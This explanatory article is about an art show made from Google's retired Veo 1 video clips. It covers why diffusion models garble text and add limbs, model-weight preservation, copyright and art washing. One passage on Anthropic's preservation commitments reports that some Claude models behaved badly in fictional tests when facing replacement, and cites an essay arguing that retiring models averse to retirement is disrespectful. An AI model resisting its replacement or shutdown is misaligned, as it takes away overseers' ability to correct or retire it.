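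In November 2026, a month after the show opened, Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which generates up to 15 seconds of video in one pass, 2.5 times the length of the archive's longest clips. Leon reports in *Google Upgrades Its AI Video Generator to Make 15 Second Clips* that users can set the length to the second and that 720p video costs $0.07 per second, 30% less than before. At that price, 100,000 six-second clips would cost $42,000.

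## What the extra limbs and unreadable words show about the model

Mortin's claim that visual models treat text more as texture than as language fits writing that nobody asked for, such as shop signs in the background of a street scene. It fits less well when the words were in the prompt. In that case, Google researchers traced much of the trouble to the component that processes the prompt, which often has little information about spelling. The extra legs probably have a cause closer to Mortin's idea, because a diffusion model can produce a picture that is right in each small area but wrong as a whole. Nobody appears to have published experiments on the causes of these errors in Veo 1, so all of this is inferred from other models.

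### How noise becomes a clip

The network inside a diffusion model learns to remove noise by predicting it. In the notation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a training clip with noise added is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original clip, ε is the noise and ᾱₜ is the share of signal left at step t. That share falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing but noise remains. The training loss, which engineers try to make as small as possible, is

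L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise, and E means an average over many clips, steps and patches of noise. The loss is the average squared difference between the added noise and the network's prediction.

For example, a colour value might be 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, at a step where the signal share is 0.25. If the noise is −0.4, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or 0.054. If the network predicts noise of −0.3, the loss for this value is only 0.01, but solving the first formula for x₀ gives 0.627 instead of 0.8.

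The same error in the predicted noise changes the recovered value far more when there is more noise. An error of 0.1 moves the value by almost 1, which is half the scale, at a signal share of 0.01, but by only about 0.01 at a share of 0.99. A model therefore removes the noise gradually, often over dozens of steps, and makes a new prediction at each. The broad layout emerges early, while the predictions are still poor, and the fine detail comes late.

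A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoising network receives at every step. The denoising network was trained on captioned clips, so it has learned which pictures tend to go with which words. Many systems make one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely.

### Compression and small letters

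A six-second clip of 144 frames, at 1280 by 720 pixels with three colour values per pixel, contains about 398 million numbers. Denoising all of them at every step would take a great deal of computation, so most video models first compress the clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, called latents. They denoise the latents, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

Google has disclosed only the outline of Veo 1's design. It announced the model as a latent diffusion transformer, a diffusion model that works on latents and can compare distant parts of a clip with one another. It also said it had added detail to the captions in the training data, and it named Imagen Video, an earlier Google model, among the work Veo built on. It doesn't seem to have published how strongly Veo 1 compressed its clips or which text encoder it used, so the figures here are illustrative.

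If the model compresses each frame eightfold in both directions, a common choice, the frame becomes a grid of 160 by 90 cells, each covering 64 pixels. A letter 20 pixels high spans 2.5 cells. A capital E has three bars and two gaps in that height, so each cell has to record about two of these five strips, including where the dark part stops. A small error in a cell's numbers only slightly changes a patch of grass, but in the E it can close a gap and leave something like a B, or no letter at all. A title 200 pixels high spans 25 cells, so an error of that size is much less likely to make it unreadable.

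This explanation is plausible but incomplete. *VTR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models by generating videos containing text at two resolutions. MiniMax H3 made fewer errors at the higher resolution, while LTX-2.3 got nearly every word wrong at both. So extra pixels do little unless a model can already spell to some extent.

Anyone can measure how much detail compression loses in an open model, but nobody outside Google can do this for Veo 1. The test is to run a real video of a newspaper page through the compressor and the decoder without generating anything. Any text that becomes illegible was lost to compression.

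### Where the extra legs come from

The training loss contains no rule about how many legs a horse has. In fact, it doesn't apply to generated horses at all. Every comparison in this kind of training is between a network's prediction and the noise in a real clip, and the horses in real clips nearly all have four legs. A six-legged horse that appears months later, in answer to a prompt, costs the model nothing. (Companies can add a later training stage in which people or software rate finished clips. Google doesn't seem to have said whether Veo 1 had one.)

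The expected loss, measured as squared error, is lowest when the model predicts the mean of everything that might lie under the noise. If a pixel is equally likely to belong to a dark leg, at −0.6, or to bright grass, at 0.4, the best prediction is −0.1, a murky colour that matches neither. Early in the process, a galloping horse is therefore likely to have a smear where its legs could be. Later steps have to sharpen that smear, and nothing guarantees that they will produce exactly four legs.

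The best evidence for this sort of account comes from much simpler pictures. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) trained small models on tiny grey images of clothes, and some of the results were trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. They also derived formulas for what a model should produce if each pixel depended only on a small window around it. Given the same starting noise, the formulas produced the same three-legged trousers without any training. In the last stages of denoising, the window was less than about five pixels wide, so two areas further apart than that could each become a trouser leg regardless of what the other became.

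According to their theory, a network that minimised the loss perfectly on a finite set of pictures could only reproduce those pictures. These models make something new because they fall short of that minimum and join patches from different training images in combinations that look right locally. This process allows them to invent a pair of trousers, but it also produces the third trouser leg.

The theory covers only models without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares distant parts of a picture, so it doesn't show that Veo 1 had to produce six-legged horses in order to produce new ones. When Kamb and Ganguli tested their formulas on a model with attention, the median match on small colour photographs was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.9 for the simpler models. Attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the patchwork. Veo 1 also had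 attention and still produced extra limbs, so locality is probably only part of the reason.

An image model can draw hands with the wrong number of fingers even if nothing hides the fingers in its training pictures. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 5,000 photographs of unobstructed hands against a plain white background, and it produced hands with six to eight fingers. Of about 130 generated images that they labelled, 40 had too many or too few fingers. The paper doesn't say that this was a random sample, so 31% isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate. A popular explanation for bad hands is that training pictures rarely show all five fingers clearly, because people hold cups or put their hands in their pockets. Hidden fingers may still make the error more common.

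Aithal and colleagues propose that the model blends neighbouring possibilities. They trained a toy model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and it sometimes produced numbers in between that were not in the data. The correct prediction jumps abruptly from one cluster to the next, but the network's prediction changes smoothly. When they replaced the network with the exact formula, the in-between numbers disappeared, which is strong evidence for their explanation in the toy case. For hands, their argument rests mainly on the resemblance to the toy case and on a warning sign found there, predictions that keep changing late in the process, which also identified many of the bad hands.

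This explanation would fit a galloping horse well. A picture partway between one with the legs gathered and one with them stretched out would have some legs from each, and could easily have six legs. Nobody seems to have tested this on horses, though.

In video, the model also has to keep the number of limbs consistent over time. A galloping horse's legs cross and hide one another many times in six seconds, and whenever a leg reappears, the model has to match it to one from before. This common explanation for extra limbs has some indirect support. *HumanScore* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and Peking University, tested thirteen video models on 51 types of human movement at three levels of difficulty. Scores fell as the movements got harder, and one model duplicated a person's limbs during a cartwheel. But the overall scores also reflect jerky motion and impossible joint angles, so they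 can't show how much of the decline is due to limbs hiding each other.

### Whether the gibberish is texture

The closest thing to a test of Mortin's claim is an experiment in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025). Lu, Wang and colleagues trained models on pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two, such as 2 and 9 above 7 and 4. The models soon drew convincing digits, but for a long time the sums didn't match in most of their pictures.

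With more training, one type of network got 20.6% of the sums right and a transformer got about 90%, compared with about 7% for four random digits. The networks did this by copying combinations from the training set, not by learning arithmetic. Lu and colleagues had held back 200 of the 670 valid combinations from training, and fewer than 0.5% of the generated pictures showed a valid combination from outside the training set.

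They also measured how much the prediction for one digit depended on that digit's own part of the picture. A score of 1 means that nothing else mattered, so a high score means the network formed each digit largely independently of the other three. The weaker network stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer also started high, but its score fell as it began to memorise.

The same thing happened with language. A model trained on pictures of 1,000 common English words first produced blurs, then clear letters in meaningless order, and finally copies of the training words. The middle stage is very close to what Mortin describes, and it matches the parts of Veo 1's gibberish made of real letters. The marks that only resemble letters are more like the blurry stage, or like damage from compression.

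However, these models were given no prompt and had to learn spelling from images alone. A video model is in roughly the same position when a prompt asks for a busy street without specifying the text on the signs. If the prompt includes the words, the model doesn't have to invent them and would probably do better.

How well a model renders words depends on its text encoder. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) point out in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* that most encoders of the time cut a prompt into chunks and looked up each chunk in a table. A common word is usually a single chunk, and its entry in the table doesn't list its letters. In the paper's simple spelling test, T5-XXL, the encoder in Google's image model Imagen, could spell only 66% of the most common English words, while ByT5, which processes text byte by byte and so receives every letter, could spell 98%.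 T5-XXL did a little better on somewhat rarer words, probably because it receives them in several chunks.

The researchers then trained five image models on the same pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the encoder. Only three of the encoders received the letters in each word. Each model had to draw four images of a sign for each of 500 words, and text-recognition software checked the results. The models whose encoders received the letters scored at least 25 percentage points higher on the most common words and at least 30 points higher on the rarest.

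The paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 75% to 94% on common words and 47% to 83% on rare ones. The gain on common words is only 19 points, so the baseline there is presumably a different model, most likely a version of Imagen that had trained for much longer. Either way, the change removed much of the problem without altering the part of the system that makes the pictures.

Some of the errors are hard to explain if the models treat writing only as texture. When Liu and colleagues asked for irregular past tenses such as "fought", the spelling-blind models wrongly added "-ed" in 11% of images, producing words like "fighted". Small children make the same mistake for a similar reason, since they know the meaning and the usual rule but not the irregular form. If a model handled writing purely as a pattern of marks, we would not expect it to produce "fighted" more often than any other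 string of letters.

Other errors remained whichever encoder the model used. Letters were missing, repeated, merged or misshapen. Liu and colleagues call these layout issues and attribute them to the part of the model that draws the picture. "Texture" is a fair description of these errors.

Repeating a prompt helps tell the two kinds of error apart. If a model misspells a word every time, the encoder probably lacks the spelling, whereas occasional errors suggest trouble with drawing. Among the most common words, the spelling-blind models got 10% or more wrong in all four images, which the models with ByT5 encoders never did. This check is possible with the Veo 1 archive only if several Google employees happened to ask for the same sign.

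These were still images of 64 by 64 pixels, and video is harder. The remedy was to add a small ByT5 encoder alongside T5-XXL, which increased the total encoder size by only 4.8%. Raters found that the combined model followed ordinary prompts about as well as before, while models with ByT5 alone did worse. Google Research published this work in December 2022, seventeen months before Google announced Veo.

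It isn't public whether Veo 1 included anything of the kind. The garbled writing in its clips doesn't settle the matter, because an encoder can't pass on the spelling of a sign that the prompt never mentioned. If most of the writing in Mortin's panels comes from such signs, her claim probably holds. If Google staff typed the words and Veo 1 garbled them, the encoder may be largely responsible. One would need to see the prompts to tell which of these happened.

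### How current models do

Video models still make both kinds of error, and the differences between models are large. *T2VTextBench* (2025) had people judge the on-screen text of ten leading models and found that the models rendered text unreliably, especially when it had to change or move during the clip.

The October 2026 test by Huang and colleagues sets a much harder task than producing a shop sign. Each of its 300 prompts requires several pieces of text, with a median of about 100 words and symbols per ten-second video. The main measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number requested, capped at 1. Of the eleven models tested, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 did best at 0.250, or roughly one error for every four words requested. MiniMax H3 scored 0.447 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored 0.641.

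Kling 3.0, by the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 0.979, meaning almost none of the requested text was right. Yet the software that graded the videos could make out some writing in about 80% of the places where text belonged. Mortin's description fits this 2026 model well, even though the prompts spelled out every word. Veo 1's age doesn't seem enough to explain its gibberish.

One way to reduce unreadable text is to correct it in a still image before animating it. Huang and colleagues had an AI agent generate a first frame with an image model, check and correct its text, and then pass it to MiniMax H3 to animate. The agent also reviewed the finished videos and could try again. The error rate fell from 0.447 to 0.302. They didn't test any Google model, so their results can't show how much Google's models have improved since Veo 1.

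In *HumanScore*, Veo 3.1 Fast, the quicker version of Google's current Veo model, scored 78.4 out of 100 for avoiding extra limbs, the lowest of the thirteen models. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 91.9, Wan 2.2 scored 96.1, and real videos scored 100.

The formula behind the score of 78.4 subtracts points for how many frames contain a fault, how severe it is and how long it lasts, so the score doesn't mean that about a fifth of the clips had extra limbs. For example, a clip with moderate faults (0.3 on a scale up to 1) in 20% of its frames, and a longest unbroken run of 10%, would score 79. The test covers only one person at a time in front of a fixed camera, which is easier than a crowd.

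Newer models don't reliably do better. Wan 2.6 scored 85.8 for extra limbs, about ten points lower than the older Wan 2.2. One possible reason is that newer models generate livelier movement, which creates more chances for an extra limb to appear. *HumanScore* reports a general trade-off between expressive motion and stable bodies.

Severe distortions of the body seem to be fairly rare, at least by one count. *PhyMotion* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check 3,000 randomly chosen generated videos, and Gemini flagged 2.7% of them, or about 80. Milder distortions are probably more common, and some kinds of scene are harder than others. *REMEDY* (2026), a test of generated medical videos, includes a video of an injection in which the fingers lengthen and merge. Most of this research concerns people, but *Thinking with Frames* (2026) lists extra limbs, like those of the six-legged horse,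 among the standard faults in generated animals.

High scores on some automatic tests are poor evidence that a model has stopped adding limbs. *HuM-Eval* (2026) describes a realistic clip, set in a kitchen, of a man with an extra arm. VBench, a widely used set of automatic tests, gave the clip 1.00, and another older test gave it 96.77. Both apparently responded to the good lighting and sharp detail.

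Nobody has published a comparable score for Veo 1, so it isn't possible to say how much Google has improved on it. The standard prompts in *HumanScore* can't be run on a retired model, but the paper's measurements also work on ordinary video files. Someone with access to the archive could use them to count the extra limbs.

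## Whether a retired model's videos should be kept, and by whom

Only Google can do that count for now, because most of the archive is private. The company could keep it private, give artists a selection (as Tarighian did), publish the whole archive with its prompts, or preserve the model's weights so that Veo 1 could run again. Storing the weights costs so little that there is little excuse for deleting them. Whether to publish the archive is harder to judge, because the clips may show real people or contain material that Google's testers deliberately requested.

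| What Google does | Who can watch the clips | Who can measure how often errors occurred | Who can try a new prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the clips private and deletes the weights | Google | Google | Nobody |
| Gives artists a selection | The artists and their visitors | Google | Nobody |
| Publishes all the clips and prompts | Anyone | Anyone, for the prompts staff used | Nobody |
| Stores the weights privately | Depends on what it does with the clips | Google | Google, if it restarts the model |
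| Releases the weights | Anyone can make new ones | Anyone with the right hardware | Anyone with the right hardware |

### What the clips alone can't show

A clip records one attempt. Only someone with the model's weights could ask for a horse on dry sand instead of wet grass, or run the same prompt a hundred times and count how many of the horses have six legs. Recreating an old clip also requires the weights, along with the clip's prompt, its settings and its starting noise, which software usually stores as a single number called a seed.

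A selection is even worse for judging how typical an error was. Suppose the archive holds 200,000 clips and one in 400 shows an animal with extra legs. Those 500 clips would be enough to fill a gallery, and visitors might conclude that Veo 1 usually made this error. A random sample would allow an estimate of the rate. If 30 out of 1,000 randomly drawn clips had extra limbs, the rate for the whole archive would probably be between 2% and 4%. Even this estimate would describe only the clips that staff saved. They may have deleted dull or hopeless ones, and they chose their prompts for their own reasons.

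Nobody has reported whether the artists received prompts and dates with their clips, and Tan's word searches don't show whether they did. Prompts take up almost no space, since 200,000 of them at 200 characters each come to 40 megabytes, roughly the size of ten short clips. They are also easy to lose, because a video file needn't contain its prompt, which may exist only in a log that engineers delete when they close the service.

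Conservators of digital art already distinguish between a recording of a work and a working copy. In the 1990s Theresa Duncan made three CD-ROM games for girls, which later computers couldn't run. Rhizome, a New York nonprofit devoted to digital art, put them online in 2015 using emulation, in which software imitates an old computer well enough to run the original program. Emulation lets visitors make their own choices in the games, while a film of someone playing them would have been easier to make but would show only that player's choices.

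Veo 1's weights are the counterpart of Duncan's discs. Rhizome could work from copies of the discs outside the publisher's control because shops had sold them, but Google never sold or released the weights. Besides the weights, a conservator would need the text encoder, the decoder and the code that connects them, and that code may depend on Google's own chips.

### What it costs to keep a model

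Tarighian's point that old models cost too much to keep running is about chips, and it is much stronger than any argument about the cost of storage. ybelkada's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a copy of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, takes up 5.48 gigabytes. Google hasn't published Veo 1's size. If it were twenty times as large, storing it would cost about $26 a year at two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical cloud price. Renting eight AI chips all year at $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000, even if nobody used the model. A popular service would need many more chips.

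The clips may well cost more to store than the model, though Google could easily afford either. At 4 megabytes each, 200,000 clips would take up 800 gigabytes and cost about $190 a year to store.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) also distinguishes keeping a model available to the public from preserving its weights. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models, but calls preserving weights a "small and low-cost first step".

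A company could also store a model and run it now and then. Readers discussed this under *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the forum LessWrong. One expected occasional runs to have most of the costs of full-time service and few of the benefits. The reply was that most of the money goes on serving millions of users, so a monthly run would need very little computing power, unless the old software was hard to get working again. The reply seems right about computing power, but the software problem gets worse with time. An engineer could probably restart Veo 1 fairly easily in 2026, but by 2036 the chips and code libraries it was built for may be gone, and somebody would have to do for Veo 1 what Rhizome did for the games.

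Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and to developers who ask for it, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. This is a looser use of "retired" than Google's, since people can still talk to Opus 3. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for its other models. Access on request would suit an old video model, because a few dozen artists and researchers could share a handful of chips and wait in a queue.

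### Anthropic's promise and its limits

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses heavily in-house from then on. If Google made the same promise, it would protect future models like Veo 1, whether or not Veo 1 counts as internal.

Two of Anthropic's reasons apply well to Veo 1. Some users value a particular old model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers can still learn from comparing old models with new ones. Its other reasons concern language models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement. More speculatively, Anthropic thinks retirement might matter morally to the models themselves. Starlight (2026) goes further in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, arguing that it is disrespectful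 to retire models that are averse to retirement. The evidence for this is the models' statements about their own retirement, but Veo 1 produced only silent video, so the case for keeping it has to rest on its value to people.

The promise has exceptions. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it might have to delete weights if the law required it, but that it will try to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. Mowshowitz had objected that a promise that lasts only as long as the company leaves the weights at risk, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over.

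Storing a retired model doesn't give outsiders access to it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4 as retired since June 2026 and acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models they are studying. The company hopes to make past models public again but gives no date.

No comparable promise by Google has turned up. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), which collects dates from the companies' own pages, lists when Google will withdraw models and what will replace them, but has nothing about keeping weights. It also reports that Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December 2026. This would keep businesses' software working, but for someone trying to repeat an old result it would be worse than an error message, because the response would come from a different model.

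Google may well have kept Veo 1's weights. Its engineers would have had good reason to compare Veo 2 with its predecessor, and deleting the weights would have saved almost nothing. But outsiders have no assurance that the files exist or that anyone is responsible for them.

### How Stable Diffusion 1.5 survived

The publicly released weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 2022 model Nakamura likes, remained available after the AI company Runway stopped hosting them. Runway removed the model's Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024. A developer who posts as dn6 explained at the time that some software had stopped working because it looked for files at Runway's address. People who had already saved the files could keep using them, and others could point their software to another copy.

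Several copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 are still online. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers one with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so the two files are almost certainly identical. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, a community group's page that hosts another copy, shows 2.36 million downloads. Many of those were probably automatic, but plenty of people evidently had a use for the model.

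Some people had good reason to want an older version of Stable Diffusion gone. Stanford researchers had found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION, the database used to train Stable Diffusion, and identified this lightly filtered version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway took it down days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still public. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. The article doesn't give the version number, but the timing fits 1.5. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted companies to withdraw such "tainted models" from distribution.

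The copies that let artists keep working with the model also keep it available to people who want to make abusive images. Once a company releases the weights, it can't control which of these users keep access. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a more disturbing case, in which users of the site Civitai organised to save models built to imitate real people after the site banned them. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face and considered this archiving too.

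Storing Veo 1's weights privately avoids that risk, so it makes sense to decide on storage and release separately. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reported in July that Anthropic was the only major AI lab not to have signed a letter on open weights. Google had therefore presumably signed, but there is no indication that it has released any Veo model's weights. The case for releasing Veo 1 is fairly weak anyway, since better video models with public weights already exist. Its value is mostly historical, and a historian could manage with supervised access.

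### Reasons to hold the archive back

Google hasn't publicly explained why it keeps the remaining clips private, so its reasons can only be guessed at. Staff testing a video model may well type celebrities' names, or upload a colleague's photograph if the tool allows it. Testers also deliberately ask for violent or sexual scenes to test the filters. Publishing the prompts could expose people further, because a prompt might name someone who might not be recognizable from the picture alone.

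These are good reasons to check the archive before publishing it, but they don't justify withholding all of it forever. One person could watch 200,000 six-second clips in about eight 40-hour weeks, and software could find many of the obvious problems first. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would take less than two hours of viewing, plus time for the doubtful cases. Google could then publish most of that sample with its prompts and say how many clips it had removed and why. The sample would be enough to answer most questions about typical errors, with a small fraction of the risk of publishing the whole archive.

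Training data may worry Google more. Creators and picture agencies have accused several AI companies of training on their work without permission. Werdmuller (2024), in *Runway Ripped Off YouTube Creators*, quotes an investigation which found that Runway had trained a video model on thousands of scraped YouTube videos and on pirated films. *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in California let most of Getty Images' copyright suit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, go ahead. A public archive would let film-makers search for clips that closely resembled their films, which would be useful evidence in a case like that. Film-makers would therefore want the videos published for the same reason that Google would be cautious about publishing them.

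In 2023 Google DeepMind let anyone download the images and videos from "Visualising AI", a project by 13 artists whom it said it had paid (Axios, *Dreamy and complex*, 2023). That was much easier than releasing Veo 1's videos would be, because the company had commissioned a modest number of finished works and knew who had made each one.

If Google doesn't want to publish the Veo 1 archive, it could deposit a copy with a library or museum. Archives often accept private papers on the condition that, for some years, only approved researchers may read them, and the same terms could work for video. The main advantage is that the videos' survival would no longer depend on one company's continuing interest. Film studios threw out many silent films once they had no commercial use for them, and a 2013 study for the Library of Congress found that only 14% of American silent features survived in their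 original format.

### Who owns the clips

Under US law, probably nobody owns the copyright in most of the videos. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright doesn't cover material made purely by AI, and that, with the technology then generally available, a prompt alone doesn't give the user enough control to count as the author.

To illustrate this, the Office asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about light and focus. The image matched some of the instructions but not others, and it included a human hand holding the newspaper, which nobody had requested. The Office reasoned that the user supplied an idea and the system largely determined how it was expressed. A six-legged horse generated from a prompt that asked only for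 a horse would be an even clearer example.

Picking the best of many attempts doesn't obviously make someone an author either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor whose comments the Office quotes, compares it to looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset in a shop that sells savanna paintings, where the shopper may find exactly the right one but didn't paint it.

The courts have ruled on a narrower question, whether a picture can be copyrighted when a machine is named as its sole author. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* explains that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named a machine as the sole author of "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" when he applied to register it, and claimed only to own the copyright. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the federal appeals court in Washington. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court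 declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court's decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore stands, but the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question itself. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case.

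Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture, so his defeat doesn't decide whether a person who works hard on the prompts counts as the author. Jason Allen, who won an art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with an image made with the AI generator Midjourney, is suing over that question. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If Allen wins, some of the Veo 1 clips might have human authors. Those authors would be Google employees, and US law normally gives an employer the copyright in what its staff create as part of their jobs.

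The artists have a better claim to their own works. The Copyright Office accepts that a person can own a creative selection or arrangement of AI-made material. Its 2023 registration of a comic book covered the text and the layout but not the individual Midjourney images. Nakamura's collage would probably get similar treatment, so she could object if someone copied the arrangement but not if they reused a single clip. Mortin's claim would rest on whatever creative choices she made in turning the marks into knitting. Tan's choreography qualifies for federal copyright only if she recorded it or wrote it down, because the law protects works in a fixed form.

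Google's control over the archive therefore seems to rest mainly on having the files. Similarly, no copyright protects a Rembrandt, but the museum that holds it can still decide who may photograph it. Google can set conditions before sharing the files, and its employees have duties of confidentiality. Nobody has reported what terms the artists accepted.

If one of them posted all her clips online in breach of such terms, Google might have a claim against her. It would have much more trouble stopping a stranger who downloaded them, because the stranger wouldn't have agreed to the terms and there would probably be no copyright to enforce. The stranger would still have to be careful with clips that showed real people or closely copied someone's film. But the lack of copyright doesn't give anyone a right to see the clips still on Google's servers.

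## Whether a show organised from inside Google can be critical of it

Google decides who gets copies of the archive, so it had some power over "Post Generation" before the artists started work. According to the coverage, the show criticises AI video models and the speed at which companies replace them. It does not single out Google, but that doesn't make it an advertisement. Whether the artists were free to go further depends on money, approval and contracts, and nobody has reported on these.

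The show is easy to criticise because a Google employee organised it, supplied the footage and presumably chose the artists. She says her job includes helping people feel something other than dread about new models. Visitors may leave thinking a little better of Google, and old errors such as six-legged horses make its newer models look good by comparison, perhaps better than they deserve. An artist who wanted to attack the company might never have been invited, in which case nobody at Google would have needed to censor anything.

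### The protest by Sora's testers

Critics say a company is "art washing" when it uses its association with artists to improve its reputation. The clearest such accusation against an AI company came on 26 November 2024, from artists testing OpenAI's video model Sora before its release. They gave the public access to the model through a Hugging Face page and posted an open letter to "corporate AI overlords".

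*Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reproduces the letter. Jake Elwes, an artist who helped organise the protest, signed it by name, as did Memo Akten and more than a dozen other artists and groups. Some testers signed anonymously. More than 600 artists signed in total, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*. By the letter's estimate, OpenAI had offered access to about half that number, so many of the signatories must have been sympathisers.

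The testers' main complaint was that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for OpenAI, a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI would pick a few of them through a competition and screen their films, but pay them very little. It also had to approve every video before a tester could share it.

The signatories did not object to AI as a tool for art. They wanted OpenAI to be more open and to support artists beyond "PR stunts", and toolmakers to pay artists fairly. They also urged other artists to use open-source video models or train their own.

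The access lasted about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. Users made 217 videos in that time, by Elwes's count. OpenAI could end it quickly because the model was still running on the company's own computers. Goldman (2024) points out in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that a leak of the code and weights would have been far more damaging.

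OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that taking part was voluntary and that testers didn't have to give feedback or even use the tool. The spokesperson added that the company had been glad to give the artists free access and would keep supporting them through grants, events and other programmes. This partly answers the complaint about unpaid work. But the published reply doesn't mention the approval rule, which matters more for criticism because an artist who needs the company's permission to show a video will find it easier to show a success than a failure.

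### How much of the complaint carries over

The complaint that artists are used as unpaid testers hardly applies to "Post Generation", because Google had already replaced Veo 1 twice and had little use for bug reports about it. Google does learn from artists in its Flow Sessions, where they spend six weeks with its AI film-making tools. Google says its conversations with them help it build products.

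The complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss, because the show could improve people's opinion of Google even though it couldn't sell Veo 1. Google also gave the three artists clips but kept the model. That gift looks modest by the standard of the Sora letter, which encouraged artists to use models they could run and alter themselves.

In the show's defence, an ordinary product launch would not include Mortin's panels of gibberish or Nakamura's worry that new models arrive too fast for anyone to understand them. Mortin also draws on experience as an annotator, work that AI companies seldom publicise. Tarighian was an artist before she worked for Google and, according to her biography for *Going from idea to execution in the AI era*, uses code and AI to "expose and reimagine the logic" of everyday systems.

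But a company risks little by showing the failures of a product it has retired. Ford, for example, has nothing to lose today from a joke about the Edsel, its flop of the late 1950s. A show about the mistakes of Veo 3.1, which Google still sells, would be a much better test of how much criticism Google tolerates.

Artists have worked with company engineers for decades without always serving the company's interests. In 1965 Michael Noll, an engineer at Bell Labs, exhibited computer-generated pictures at a New York gallery. He later recalled that the parent company, AT&T, tried to stop the show because it feared that computer art wouldn't look like serious research. The show went ahead because the gallery had already committed money.

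Soon afterwards, Bell Labs engineers and New York artists founded Experiments in Art and Technology, which paired artists with engineers on a much larger scale. LUMA Arles' *The Lesser-Known Experiments in Art and Technology*, about a symposium at the French arts centre, places the group in an international line of such projects that continues today. The group's best-known work was a pavilion for the 1970 world's fair in Osaka. Pepsi-Cola paid for it, quarrelled with the group over running costs and took it over soon after it opened.

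In both cases it mattered whether the company could stop the show. AT&T couldn't stop Noll's because somebody else owned the gallery, but Pepsi was paying and could have its show stopped. "Post Generation" was closer to Noll's show, at least if Google wasn't the main funder, because tiat is a nonprofit that Google doesn't own. Google could have refused to hand over the clips, but it would have had trouble closing the exhibition once it was open.

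tiat isn't cut off from the AI industry, however. Three weeks before "Post Generation", it put on a two-day exhibition with Luma, an AI video company that has nothing to do with the events site of the same name. The work came out of evening sessions at which Luma's staff taught designers and film-makers to use AI image and video tools, according to tiat's *Creative Intelligent Machines Continuum*. Some people in the city's art scene would like more company money. Threw told the reporter whose article Gray Area carries that for "pocket change" to many of these firms, San Francisco could have the most vibrant cultural scene on Earth.

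### Google's other art projects

Google also runs an official art programme, and it has published more about those projects than anyone has about "Post Generation".

| Project | Money for the artists | Who chose them | Subject | Technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataland residency and "Plus Ultra" | $25,000 each for four artists | A jury of seven, three of them from Google | Love songs, climate forecasts, a goddess oracle, early cinema | Current Google Cloud tools and the museum's own model |
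| "Gradient Canvas" | Not published | Google commissioned 13 works | Local ecology and machine perception | Google tools current in 2025 |
| LAS Art Foundation residency | Not published | Not published | Simulated living systems | Current Google tools, including Veo |
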